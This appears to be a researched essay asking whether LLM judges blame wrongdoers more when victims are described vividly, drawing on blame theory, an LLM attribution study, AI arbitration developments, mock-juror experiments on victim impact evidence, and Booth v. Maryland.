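# Do Language Model Judges Assign More Blame When Victims Are Described Vividly?

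## What counts as a vivid victim and what counts as blame

An LLM judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, used to give a verdict or score on a case, a post or another text. Psychologists and lawyers have long argued over whether human jurors and judges blame a wrongdoer more when they hear about the victim in moving detail. The same question applies to models, which learned from human writing and now do some of the reading that moderators, graders and arbitrators used to do alone. A test needs to define "vivid" and "blame" carefully, because each word covers several things and a judge can respond to one of them without responding to the rest.

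A short case in two versions makes the problem concrete. The plain version runs:

> A landlord delayed repairing a heater. The tenant spent three days in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning and recovered.

The vivid version runs:

> A landlord delayed repairing a heater. The tenant, Ruth Keller, woke in the dark with her head pounding. She was terrified that she would die there, and that her six-year-old son would come home from his grandmother's in the morning and find her. She spent three days in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning and recovered.

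The delay and the injury are the same in both texts. Researchers use the term "matched pair" for two versions of a case that differ only in the feature being tested. If a judge reliably rates the landlord's blame "medium" on the first text and "high" on the second, the description of Ruth Keller caused the increase.

### What the longer version changes

Vividness here means concrete, sensory or emotional detail about a victim that leaves the act, the intent and the severity of the harm unchanged. Severity is how bad the harm actually was, including the type of injury, the length of the hospital stay and whether the person recovered. Changing a hospital stay from three days to three weeks raises the severity, even in dry prose. The pounding head adds no injury because headache is an ordinary symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning, but a seizure would add one. The boy is at his grandmother's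 so that the delay endangers only one person. If he were asleep in the next room, it would endanger two, which would give a judge a new fact to weigh.

Identifiability is the degree to which the victim appears as a particular person. A city report counting the tenants hospitalized by faulty heaters each year has no identifiable victim, the plain version has an unnamed victim, and the vivid version names her as Ruth Keller. In psychology, the "identifiable victim effect" is people's tendency to help one named, described person more than people presented as a statistic. That effect concerns help, and may not extend to judgments of fault.

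A description can also include the victim's sympathetic traits, such as age, sex and innocence. Ruth is a woman and a mother, whereas the plain version doesn't mention the tenant's sex or family. Some traits are also evidence about who is at fault. A tenant who had taken the battery out of the carbon monoxide alarm would attract less sympathy, but she would also have contributed to her own poisoning, which affects how much of the fault is the landlord's.

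So the heater pair changes three things at once and holds only severity fixed. A gap between the two verdicts would show that the fuller description matters, but not which part of it matters. Separating the parts would take further versions of the text. Ruth's terror is also hard to classify, because it is arguably part of what the landlord's delay did to her. The tenant in the plain version was presumably frightened too, but the reader has to infer that. Someone has to decide where severity ends and vividness begins, and one workable choice is to count the injury and its course as severity and the description of the fear as vividness.

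### Five verdicts on one landlord

Judges give different kinds of answer, and the facts that should move them differ.

| Verdict | Question in the heater case | Facts that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Did the delay bring about the poisoning? | The source of the gas; whether a prompt repair would have stopped it |
| Responsibility | Must the landlord answer for it? | Causation, the duty to repair, control over the repair, what the landlord knew or should have known |
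| Blame | Did the landlord do wrong, and is the landlord at fault? | All of those, plus reasons, justifications and excuses |
| Punishment | What penalty does the landlord deserve? | Blame, severity, past conduct, the penalties the law allows |
| Compensation | What does the landlord owe the tenant? | Liability and the size of the loss, which in many legal systems includes pain and distress |

People most often confuse responsibility with blame. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) treat responsibility as the extent to which a person is accountable for an event, and blame as whether the person deserves moral criticism after considering justifications and excuses. A landlord who delayed repairing the heater because a flood had closed every road to the building may still be accountable for it but deserve little criticism.

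*Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015), a review of the psychology of moral judgment, points out that researchers have used "responsible" to mean merely causing something, having a standing duty, or being to blame. A landlord, for example, is responsible for a heater in the sense of duty even before anything has gone wrong. A study that asks a model how responsible someone is may therefore be measuring any of the three.

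Compensation is where the vivid version has the best claim to count. If the law pays for distress, the account of Ruth's fear is evidence of a loss, and a judge who awards her more after reading it may be doing the job correctly. The same sentences tell a judge nothing about whether the landlord should have repaired the heater sooner. (Whether a court errs when it lets such an account move a sentence is a separate legal dispute.)

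### Which facts theories of blame count

The psychologist Kelly Shaver proposed in 1985 that responsibility rests on five elements, which Guglielmo lists as causal contribution, awareness of the bad consequences, intent, freedom from coercion and an appreciation that the act was wrong. Blame follows after the perceiver has considered and rejected the offender's justifications and excuses. Guglielmo criticises this as an account of what people do, because no evidence shows that they withhold blame until they have heard the excuses. But Shaver meant it as an account of how people should judge, which is more useful for an LLM judge, and it does not include the victim's name, fear or family.

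In Bernard Weiner's 1995 model, blame depends on whether the person could have controlled the cause of the harm. Guglielmo objects that control cannot distinguish murder from manslaughter, since the killer could have acted otherwise in both. This objection has little force in the case of a careless landlord, where control is close to the right test.

The most detailed account is the path model in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), which puts the questions in order. A perceiver first notices that an event violated a norm, such as a tenant being poisoned in her home. The perceiver then looks for an agent who caused it. If the heater had failed without warning because of a hidden factory defect, the perceiver might feel sad or angry about the poisoning but would have no ground for blaming the landlord. Once the perceiver has identified an agent, they ask whether that agent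 caused the event intentionally. If the landlord wanted to drive the tenant out, the perceiver asks what the landlord's reasons were and whether they justify the act. If the landlord meant no harm, the perceiver asks whether the landlord should have prevented the poisoning (obligation) and could have done so (capacity).

In the path model, the heater case belongs on the unintentional path because the event being judged is the poisoning, which the landlord did not intend. But the landlord may well have put off the repair on purpose, and Yu and colleagues define intention by the action, so a deliberate delay counts as intended under their definition. If an experimenter asks a model whether the landlord "acted intentionally", a consistent judge could answer yes or no, depending on whether it takes the question to be about the delay or the poisoning.

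Malle and colleagues also distinguish blame from anger, judgments of wrongness and evaluations of events. Anger can be directed at a person, a headache or the weather. A judgment of wrongness is about an act, and an evaluation of an event ("what happened to Ruth was terrible") is about an outcome. Blame is about a person, and people expect reasons for it. They accept "it's just wrong" without further explanation, but they do not accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why". The reasons that count are ones such as cause, intent, obligation and capacity. "She was so frightened" is a good reason to call the event terrible, but a poor reason to find the landlord more at fault. Asking a model how bad an event was, or how sorry it feels for the victim, can therefore reveal a large effect of vividness without showing whether vividness also increases blame.

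Severity, however, does affect how much people blame. Guglielmo describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman in which a sculpture student welds a piece of metal. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. Her beliefs and desires affected judgments of both wrongness and blame, while the outcome affected blame but hardly changed judgments of wrongness. Similarly, people assign more blame to a driver who backs out carelessly if a bystander happens to be there. *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* also reports that whether the agent caused the harm affected blame more than wrongness.

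Vivid detail could therefore raise blame indirectly. A reader of the longer heater text may picture a worse poisoning than the hospital stay implies, and then blame the landlord for the imagined one. Both versions also leave out whether the tenant had complained and whether the landlord knew about the gas. Readers may fill these gaps in ways that raise blame, since Guglielmo notes that people sometimes infer a guilty state of mind from a bad outcome.

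That second route is central to a rival of the path model. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) proposes that people have a spontaneous reaction early on and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Ruth's terror would affect how people read the facts, making them more inclined to conclude that the landlord must have known. Weiner reverses the order, so that a judgment of responsibility produces the anger or sympathy. Malle and colleagues also allow for emotion, since their model specifies which information blame depends on but leaves open whether people process it calmly. The listed facts matter on all these accounts, which differ on whether feeling can come before people assess those facts. For human beings, that is a question for experiments.

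### How a model arrives at a label

An LLM judge's only input is text. A person or program sends it the case and instructions, such as "How much is the landlord to blame? Answer no, low, medium or high." The model computes a probability for every token (fragment of text) that could come next. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Some judges produce only the label, while others write out their reasoning (chain-of-thought) first.

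The software usually picks each token partly at random. If the model gives "medium" a probability of 55% and "high" 40%, the same heater text will be rated "high" in about four runs out of ten. Users can set the software to always take the most probable token, which removes most of this variation, but tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. How often a model gives different answers to identical text is its noise floor, and a gap between the plain and vivid versions is meaningful only if it is larger than that.

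Yu and colleagues built a test of this form. In one case, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. Workers are cleaning inside one, which the platoon leader knows but the general does not. The platoon leader picks that building anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order, and the strike injures them. The model rates the general, the platoon leader and the soldier separately for responsibility and for blame, choosing high, medium, low or no each time. Two psychology experts had rated the same questions and given the same label 86.8% of the time. The researchers kept only those 7,639 questions.

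Even on those questions, the best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the human label just 58% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Most models matched the exact label less often for blame than for responsibility, yet did better at ranking the people in a case by blame. They could often tell who was worse but still misjudge how much blame each person deserved. This is a concern here because the heater pair has only one wrongdoer, so a vividness effect would show up in how much blame the model assigns.

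The researchers also used activation steering on five small models, of roughly one to eight billion parameters. They located directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to the facts in the theories, pushed the activity along those directions while the models ran, and recorded how the labels changed. In all five models, strengthening "intention" or "obligation" at the middle-to-late layers raised responsibility and blame, and weakening them lowered both. "Controllability", the nearest thing to capacity in the path model, had the fewest reliable effects. So these models' verdicts do depend on some of the facts that should matter. The test was not designed to show whether they also depend on facts that should not matter.

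### Where models judge in 2026

Those answers did not affect anyone's liability. Outside the laboratory, platforms use language models to help decide whether posts break their rules, and AI developers use them to grade other models' output. A moderation model typically returns a label such as "harassment" and a grading model returns a score, so neither assigns blame directly. However, Yu and colleagues warn that misplaced blame in moderation can lead a platform to treat a victim as the violator.

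Adjudication comes closer to a verdict, and there the gap between what has been announced and what is in use is wide. The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider of private dispute resolution, opened its AI Arbitrator to cases on 3 November 2025, according to its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The tool takes two-party construction disputes argued on paper, and both sides must opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties file their statements and evidence and check the model's summaries of them. The model then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the model's analysis or its draft, so only the human arbitrator would be in a position to notice if the wording of one side's story had swayed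 the draft.

As of March 2026 the tool had produced no awards, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026). The association advertises "early results" of 20 to 25% faster resolution and at least 35% lower cost. Quinn Emanuel's article gives similar figures despite reporting no awards, so they probably come from projections or trials. Construction disputes decided on paper also seldom involve anyone like Ruth Keller. That could change, because the association expects to expand into consumer and employment law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

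California has since enacted Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It provides that an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text reproduced by the bill tracker GovBuddy (*SB 574*, 2026). Under the state's usual timetable, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from a January draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the association's tool. The association would presumably answer that its human arbitrators delegate nothing because they make the final decision. It is unclear from the enacted wording whether revising a machine's draft counts as delegation. The law may also be challenged under the Federal Arbitration Act. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration risks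 conflicting with that act.

Arbitrators can also consult a chatbot on their own initiative, and because arbitration is confidential, nobody knows how many do. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the consumer's petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether using ChatGPT that way would have invalidated the award.

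## What victim descriptions do to jurors and judges in experiments

Psychologists have mostly tested victim descriptions on mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a case and then choose a verdict, a sentence or an amount of damages. In these experiments, photographs of injuries make people somewhat more likely to convict, and accounts of a victim's suffering sometimes lead to longer sentences. Vivid wording alone had little effect in the few studies that isolated it. Hardly any of the research measured blame itself.

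A fuller description of the victim could raise blame in four ways. Readers may infer that the harm was worse than the bare facts imply. They may become angry with the wrongdoer or sorry for the victim. The victim may seem more truthful, or less deserving of what happened. Detail may also make one side's story easier to picture and remember. All four can happen at once, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

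### Inferring worse harm

People assign more responsibility and blame for an accident when its outcome is more severe, even if luck determined the severity. Mock jurors also award more money. Nadler and Rose (2003) report these findings in *Victim Impact Testimony and the Psychology of Punishment*, citing Jennifer Robbennolt's 2000 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies.

One explanation, which Guglielmo also noted, is that people treat the outcome as evidence of the offender's state of mind. Nadler and Rose accept physical injuries as a rough guide to state of mind, because they depend heavily on what the offender did. They think emotional harm is a poor guide, because people react so differently to the same crime. Ruth Keller's terror, for instance, is stronger evidence about Ruth than about how careless her landlord was.

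For a description to raise blame this way, it must also change how bad readers think the event was, and a single verb can do that. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and then asked how fast the cars were going. Viewers gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" than when it used "contacted". "Smashed" also made them more likely to remember broken glass that was not in the film.

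Nadler and Rose tested whether a victim's emotional harm affects the sentence people choose. They recruited 302 adults in the lobby of a university building in Chicago, of whom 208 read about a burglary and 94 about a robbery. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions. In the severe version, the victim was afraid, vulnerable and depressed, slept badly and could not stop thinking about the crime. In the mild version, she had been angry at first but had gone back to her normal activities. The control version left out how she was coping. Readers chose a sentence on a scale from probation to 18 years or more in prison.

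Readers of the severe version gave the burglar 4.4 years on average, against 2.7 years from readers of the mild version. For the robber, the averages were 4.8 and 3.1 years. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The published test statistics imply a d of about 0.5 for the burglary and 0.6 for the robbery, which psychologists would call moderate.

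But the control readers gave 4.2 and 4.3 years, which did not differ reliably from the severe version. They had evidently imagined a distressed victim. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how upset the burglary victim was at 4.97 on average, compared with 5.83 in the severe version and 3.43 in the mild one. Describing the suffering added little to what people already assumed, while news of a good recovery shortened the sentence. The same could happen with the heater case, since a reader of the plain version probably assumes carbon monoxide poisoning is frightening.

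The experiment is also better evidence about severity than about vividness. Months of depression and bad sleep are part of the injury, so the severe version described a worse harm as well as a more moving one. An earlier Australian study by Adelma Hills and Donald Thomson had a further flaw. People chose harsher sentences when they read that the victim was coping badly, but that information came from the prosecutor, while information that the victim was coping well came from the defence.

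### Anger, sympathy and disgust

Theories of blame disagree about whether people can react emotionally before they assess the facts. Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock tested this in 1998. They showed people either a neutral film clip or one of a bully beating a boy, then asked them to judge unrelated negligence cases. Those who had watched the bully held the defendants more responsible and wanted harsher punishment. The effect was weaker among people who expected to have to justify their answers.

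The anger came from a film, so the defendants' actions cannot have caused it. This supports Alicke's view that feeling can shape how people interpret a case, though it does not show that feeling usually comes before judgment. *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) describes another experiment in which unrelated anger led people to judge the same act as more intentional. Intent is a proper basis for blame, so a biased judgment of it would be hard to spot in a juror's stated reasons.

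Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice* that sad people tend to process information carefully, whereas anger inclines people to read ambiguous evidence against the accused. Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017) tested the two emotions in a simulated death penalty case in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*. All 581 participants were "death-qualified", meaning their views on capital punishment would not have kept them off such a jury. They watched the penalty phase of a trial, in which the defendant's guilt is already settled. Some heard an angry victim impact statement, some a sad one and some none. The researchers also varied whether the mitigating evidence, which favours a lighter sentence, was weak or strong.

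Unlike the sad statement, the angry one led to more death sentences. Participants who became angry during the trial were also more likely to choose a death sentence, while those who became sad were not. The angry statement did not change the measured effect of weak or strong mitigating evidence, but participants who heard it rated that evidence as less important to their decision.

An angry statement may also tell jurors what punishment the speaker thinks the defendant deserves. In one that Schweitzer and colleagues quote from a Texas trial, the victim's sister promised to haunt the killer until his execution. Most real statements are not this angry. Members of the same group analysed the wording of 195 statements from 131 capital trials and found that the main negative emotion was sadness. Ruth Keller's account expresses fear but no hostility to the landlord, so the null result for sad statements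 is probably the better guide to her case.

Sympathy for the victim may still matter. In Nadler and Rose's burglary case, readers of the severe version gave longer sentences than readers of the mild version. They also reported more sympathy (5.12 against 4.22 on a scale from 1 to 7), but no more anger or disgust. The experiment cannot show whether the sympathy caused the longer sentences or whether both followed from the belief that the victim had suffered more.

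Photographs mainly evoke disgust. Salerno and Phalen used a real lawsuit that a driver brought against the manufacturer of a guardrail that had severed his leg. All 211 mock jurors included in the analysis read a description of the injury, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg. Both sides agreed that the guardrail had severed the leg. They disputed whether the company had knowingly cut corners by making one component smaller, and the photograph had no bearing on that.

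People who saw the photograph felt more disgust. The more disgusted they were, the more they agreed with the driver's evidence on points unrelated to the injury and the less they agreed with the company's. Both tendencies were associated with finding the company liable. This looks like the process Alicke proposed, but the researchers randomly assigned only the photograph. The relationships among disgust, views of the evidence and liability are correlations, and a juror who already blamed the company might have reported more disgust for that reason.

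van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025), in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, reviewed nine experiments on whether emotion explains the effect of gruesome evidence on guilty verdicts. Six had tested disgust, and three of those, including the two with the largest groups, found that it did. Six of the eight that tested anger found no such role for it. Fear did not explain the effect in five of six, and general negative feeling did not in either of the two studies that measured it. The reviewers conclude that this counts against Alicke's model, which predicts that any strong negative reaction should push people towards guilt. That conclusion may be too strong, since most of the experiments had fewer than 50 people per condition and could have missed real effects. In one of the smaller ones, anger at the defendant did help to explain the verdicts, while anger about the crime in general did not.

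### A more credible or more deserving victim

Written signs of emotion can also change what people think of the victim. Olga Tsoudis and Lynn Smith-Lovin (1998) gave undergraduates a transcript of a victim's testimony with notes on her behaviour, such as that she was weeping with one hand on her face. Readers saw the victim more favourably when she showed strong emotion, and so punished the defendant more harshly. Nadler and Rose think such notes are a weak way to convey emotion, but they are the normal way for a language model working from a transcript, which receives only the text.

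Showing emotion can make a victim less believable. Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions*, cite research in which victims of minor crimes lost credibility when they gave emotional statements. People seem to have an idea of how upset a victim should be, so a page about a tenant's terror over a heater that only rattled might make readers doubt her.

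Credibility also varies with the reader. Peace and Forrester (2012), in *Gender, emotionality, and victim impact statements*, varied the emotionality of a statement and the genders involved, with 715 participants. Participants with more emotional empathy found the statements more credible and more emotional. Those who scored higher on a scale of legal attitudes also found them more credible and chose longer minimum sentences. These results are correlations with readers' traits, so they don't show what effect the wording had.

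A victim's character can matter even when the offender knew nothing about it. Nadler and Rose describe an experiment in which Alicke and Teresa Davis told mock jurors that a victim was either innocent or a dangerous criminal. People punished the defendant more when the victim was innocent, although the defendant could not have known which was true. Edith Greene and colleagues found that the murder of a "respectable" victim seemed a more serious crime, and that the surviving relatives seemed to have suffered more. The second finding leads back to inferred harm, since the relatives' suffering was something readers had to guess. (People also tend to see someone as more moral merely for having been wronged, which psychologists call the virtuous victim effect.)

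Moving detail can even turn people against a victim. Many people want to believe that the world is fair, and they can protect that belief by deciding that the victim deserved what happened. Dawtry and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, pooled 55 results and found that people disparaged innocent victims more when the material had a greater emotional impact. A reader upset by Ruth Keller's story might wonder why she had not opened a window. Vividness could therefore lead some readers to blame the landlord more and others to blame him less, a difference that an average would hide.

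### A story that is easy to picture and recall

The fourth route needs no emotion, because a juror who can picture one side's evidence may simply remember more of it later. Robert Reyes, William Thompson and Gordon Bower tested this in 1980 with a drunk-driving case. In the dull version of one piece of evidence, the defendant staggered at a party and knocked a bowl to the floor. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet, a detail with no bearing on how drunk he was. Vividness did not affect people's immediate judgments, but when they judged the case again two days later, their opinions had moved towards whichever side had the vivid evidence.

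If the effect depends on forgetting, it should be weak in a judge who has the whole text available when deciding, as a model usually does.

Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the wider research on vividness. Experiments comparing concrete wording with dull wording, text with pictures, and print with video mostly found no difference in persuasion, though most people find it obvious that vivid information persuades more. Individual case histories did outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson attributed this to people's general neglect of statistics. They thought vividness might matter when vivid and dull material compete for the same person's attention. This is common in disputes; the longer heater text, for example, gives Ruth Keller several sentences of detail and the landlord one bare clause.

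More recent work on gruesome evidence is consistent with this, since words have had less effect than photographs. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, gave 102 Australian students a murder case. The written evidence either described the wounds in detail or did not, and it came with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. The gruesome wording did not change the students' emotions or the conviction rate. Students who saw gruesome photographs felt stronger emotions, including more anger at the defendant, and convicted more often than students who saw no photographs. Neutral photographs also raised the conviction rate, so part of the effect may come from seeing any photograph. With only about fifty students per wording, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the words.

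One other experiment in the review by van Doorn and colleagues came close to testing vivid prose. Thompson and Dennison (2004) gave 128 students a written murder case in which the graphic version had more adjectives, more pictorial verbs and more specific terms. Readers of that version felt more stressed, but no more anguished, disturbed or shocked, and the stress did not explain their verdicts.

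Dawtry and colleagues suggest that text might have a weak effect because third-person written vignettes are less vivid than video, which shows viewers what readers have to imagine. A film could therefore have an effect even if a paragraph describing the same events has none. For a judge that reads only text, the text results are still the relevant ones.

### The named victim

Psychologists have studied how people respond to named victims mainly through experiments on charitable giving. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic invited participants to donate part of their payment to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people, an example of the identifiable victim effect.

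The identifiable victim effect has not held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the research in 2016 and found an average effect for a single identified victim equivalent to a d of about 0.10. At that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the identified victim would give more about 53% of the time, against 50% if there were no effect. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. They then repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people, after registering their plan in advance, and found no difference. Their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

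The Rokia experiment measured help rather than blame, and it compared a description of Rokia with a statistic. Both heater texts are about one tenant, so naming her is a smaller change than the one Small and colleagues tested.

### Blame, guilt, sentence and damages

These studies measured different things, so combining them into one conclusion about "victim effects" would be a mistake. The comparison below covers the main experiments with usable detail on design and outcome.

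| Experiment | What varied | People | Blame, guilt or liability | Sentence | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadler and Rose | How badly the victim was coping | 302 | Not measured | Longer when she coped badly than when she coped well; no reliable difference from no information | Not measured |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | Angry, sad or no statement | 581 | Guilt already settled | More death sentences after the angry statement only | Not measured |
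| Skorinko and colleagues | Statements describing a high or low impact | 881 in four experiments | Higher culpability ratings in the first two | More death sentences in the fourth | Not measured |
| Bright and Goodman-Delahunty | Gruesome wording and photographs | 102 | More convictions with photographs; no effect of wording | Not measured | Not measured |
| Salerno and Phalen | Photograph of the injury | 211 | Liability more likely through disgust | Not applicable | No effect |

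Skorinko and colleagues come closest to measuring blame. In their first experiment, the 181 participants included in the analysis read about a murder and then two statements, one from the victim's fiancée and one from his father. In the low-impact version, the fiancée said only that they had been planning to marry, and the father said that he was devastated and struggling to keep up at work. In the high-impact version, she said that the murder had destroyed her future, and he described the damage to his own and his wife's work and mental health. Participants rated how much the defendant was at fault, blameworthy and responsible on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a culpability score.

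The high-impact statements raised that score, and did so again in a second experiment about an armed robbery. Descriptions of the aftermath can therefore increase how much fault people assign for the same crime. These results do not isolate vividness, however, because the high-impact statements also reported more harm, as in Nadler and Rose. The score also combines blame with responsibility, which Yu and colleagues separate, and the first experiment had no group that judged the case without a statement.

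The best summary of the evidence on guilty verdicts is a 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues. According to van Doorn and colleagues, it found that gruesome photographs raise the rate of guilty verdicts slightly compared with neutral photographs, and by more compared with no photographs. Salerno found in 2017 that gruesome colour photographs raised convictions, while the same pictures in black and white did not. People who saw the colour pictures also responded less to the strength of the defence case. In the guardrail case, however, colour and black-and-white pictures produced similar emotions and verdicts.

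The evidence on sentencing is broader but inconsistent. Kunst and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions*, reviewed 36 studies and judged it too early for definite conclusions. Skorinko and colleagues report that five of the seven experiments in that review on non-capital sentences found that victim impact statements made them harsher. Of the 24 experiments on the death penalty, they report that seven found more death sentences and 17 found no effect. Such counts can understate a small effect, because small experiments often fail to detect one.

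Individual death penalty studies have produced very different results. In one, 135 people watched a recording of a real capital trial, with or without the victim impact evidence. Of those who saw that evidence, 62.5% would have imposed a death sentence, compared with 17.5% of those who did not, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Effect of Victim Impact Evidence in Capital Trials*. *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions* (2019) reports that the strength of the evidence had a strong influence, but that statements about the victim, or about what an execution would do to the defendant's family, did not. The recording may have moved people more than a shorter simulation would, but a result from 135 viewers of a single trial is weak evidence about capital cases in general.

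Salerno and Phalen found only three earlier experiments on gruesome photographs in civil cases, and each had different results. Photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound led to more findings of liability. Photographs of a child's badly twisted leg led to larger awards. Photographs of an injured hand did not affect ratings of negligence, but they made more people willing to award damages. In Salerno and Phalen's own guardrail case, the size of the award did not change. A larger award would be hard to interpret anyway, because compensation can properly cover pain.

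### Judges and real courts

Sympathy can influence trained judges too. Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 1,800 American judges and varied how sympathetic one of the parties was. In one case, the judges had to decide whether pasting a false visa into a genuine passport counted as forgery under the statute. Although the defendant's motive had no bearing on what the statute meant, the judges were more lenient when he had entered the country to earn money for his daughter's medical treatment than when he was working for a drug cartel.

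That experiment shows judges responding to irrelevant facts about the accused, not the victim. It changed his moral character as well as how he came across, so it doesn't test vividness. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn likewise varied how sympathetic a defendant was in an experiment with US federal judges. Researchers have since repeated their experiment on language models.

Studies of real sentences mostly find smaller effects than the experiments do. Dufour (2021) examined 1,332 Canadian sentencing rulings and found that victim impact statements did not contribute to longer custodial sentences. Victims were more likely to submit a statement when the crime was more severe, so simply comparing cases with and without statements would have been misleading. The lack of an effect is notable because Canada's Criminal Code requires judges to take a significant impact on the victim into account (Dufour,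 Ternes and Stinson, 2023, *Victim impact statements, sentencing*). Skorinko and colleagues cite a related analysis in which oral delivery and a larger number of statements were associated with longer sentences, though both could reflect the gravity of the crime.

Two older American studies that Nadler and Rose discuss also had different results. In one, Robert Davis and Barbara Smith decided at random which victims in the Bronx would have a statement prepared, and they found no effect on sentencing. Because the choice was random, differences between the cases are unlikely to explain that result. The other study found that victims' participation made prison more likely than probation but did not lengthen the term. Judges also often work within guidelines that leave little room for a description to affect the sentence.

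### What mock juries leave out

Real jurors sit through whole trials, deliberate together and know that their verdict will change someone's life. Nadler and Rose's participants were given a chocolate chip cookie to fill in a two-page questionnaire over lunch, which took three to five minutes. Van Doorn and colleagues suspect that experiments understate emotional effects, because gruesome evidence may affect jurors more strongly in a real courtroom.

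Deliberation could weaken the effect of a victim description, if jurors talk each other out of a hasty reaction, or strengthen it, if the angriest jurors win over the rest. Bryan Myers and Jack Arbuthnot had students deliberate in a 1999 study. Afterwards, individual students who had received a victim impact statement were more likely to favour the death penalty, but the groups' collective verdicts showed no such difference.

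The samples are another weakness. Many of the experiments used students, and six of the nine in the review of gruesome evidence used convenience samples, made up of the people who were easiest to recruit. Nadler and Rose had a more varied group but excluded anyone with legal training.

These gaps matter a great deal for predicting what a jury will do, but some matter less for an LLM judge. A model that grades or moderates a text typically works from a short written account, answers without discussing it with anyone and has nothing at stake. Its task is therefore closer to filling in a questionnaire in a lobby than to serving on a jury, though the model may not respond to the text as a person would.

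## When courts let victims' suffering influence a decision

A judge who gives a longer sentence after hearing how a victim suffered may be biased, or may be following the law. American courts have argued over this since the 1980s, mainly in death penalty cases. The Supreme Court banned victim impact evidence from capital sentencing in 1987 and allowed it again four years later. Justices on both sides agreed that harm matters in law, but disagreed about whether a family's grief bears on how much a particular murderer is to blame, and whether jurors can hear about that grief and still focus on the defendant.

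### The ban

In 1983 John Booth and an accomplice robbed and murdered Irvin and Rose Bronstein, aged 78 and 75, in their Baltimore home. Maryland law required a victim impact statement, so an official interviewed four of the couple's relatives. The son, who had found the bodies at four in the afternoon, said he now noticed that hour every day, even without a clock nearby. The daughter said she could not look at a kitchen knife without thinking of the murders. After failing to keep the statement out, Booth's lawyer asked the prosecutor to read it aloud instead of calling the relatives, because he feared that live witnesses would inflame the jury more. The jury heard one statement about both victims and chose death for the husband's murder and life imprisonment for the wife's.

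In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a death sentence by a vote of five to four. Justice Lewis Powell started from the rule that a jury choosing between life and death must look at the individual defendant and the circumstances of the crime. Anything else had to bear on the defendant's "personal responsibility and moral guilt". But a murderer, he reasoned, often knows nothing about the victim's family and rarely chooses a victim because of the effect on other people. Powell quoted a California court's view that culpability depends on what an offender controls, such as whether to plan the killing or attack someone vulnerable, and not on who will mourn the victim.

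Powell conceded that some offenders know what their crime will do to a family, and that such knowledge can make them more culpable. He still excluded the evidence because he thought it would make death sentences arbitrary. The Bronsteins' relatives were articulate, but another family might grieve as much and express it badly, and some victims leave no family. Jurors might also punish a killer more because the victim was a "sterling member of the community". The defence would struggle to rebut the evidence, because a lawyer can't easily show that a bereaved daughter is exaggerating her sleeplessness, and attacking the victim's character would start a "mini-trial" that shifted attention from the defendant to the victim.

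The statement also contained the relatives' opinions. The son thought his parents had been "butchered like animals", and the daughter did not believe the killers could ever be rehabilitated. Powell held that the State's only possible purpose in presenting these opinions was to inflame the jury.

The ban covered only capital sentencing. In footnotes, the majority left open whether victim impact statements could be used in other cases and accepted that facts about a victim can matter at trial. For example, evidence that the victim was peaceful may rebut a claim that the victim attacked first. The California court had also said that bereavement is relevant to damages in a civil action.

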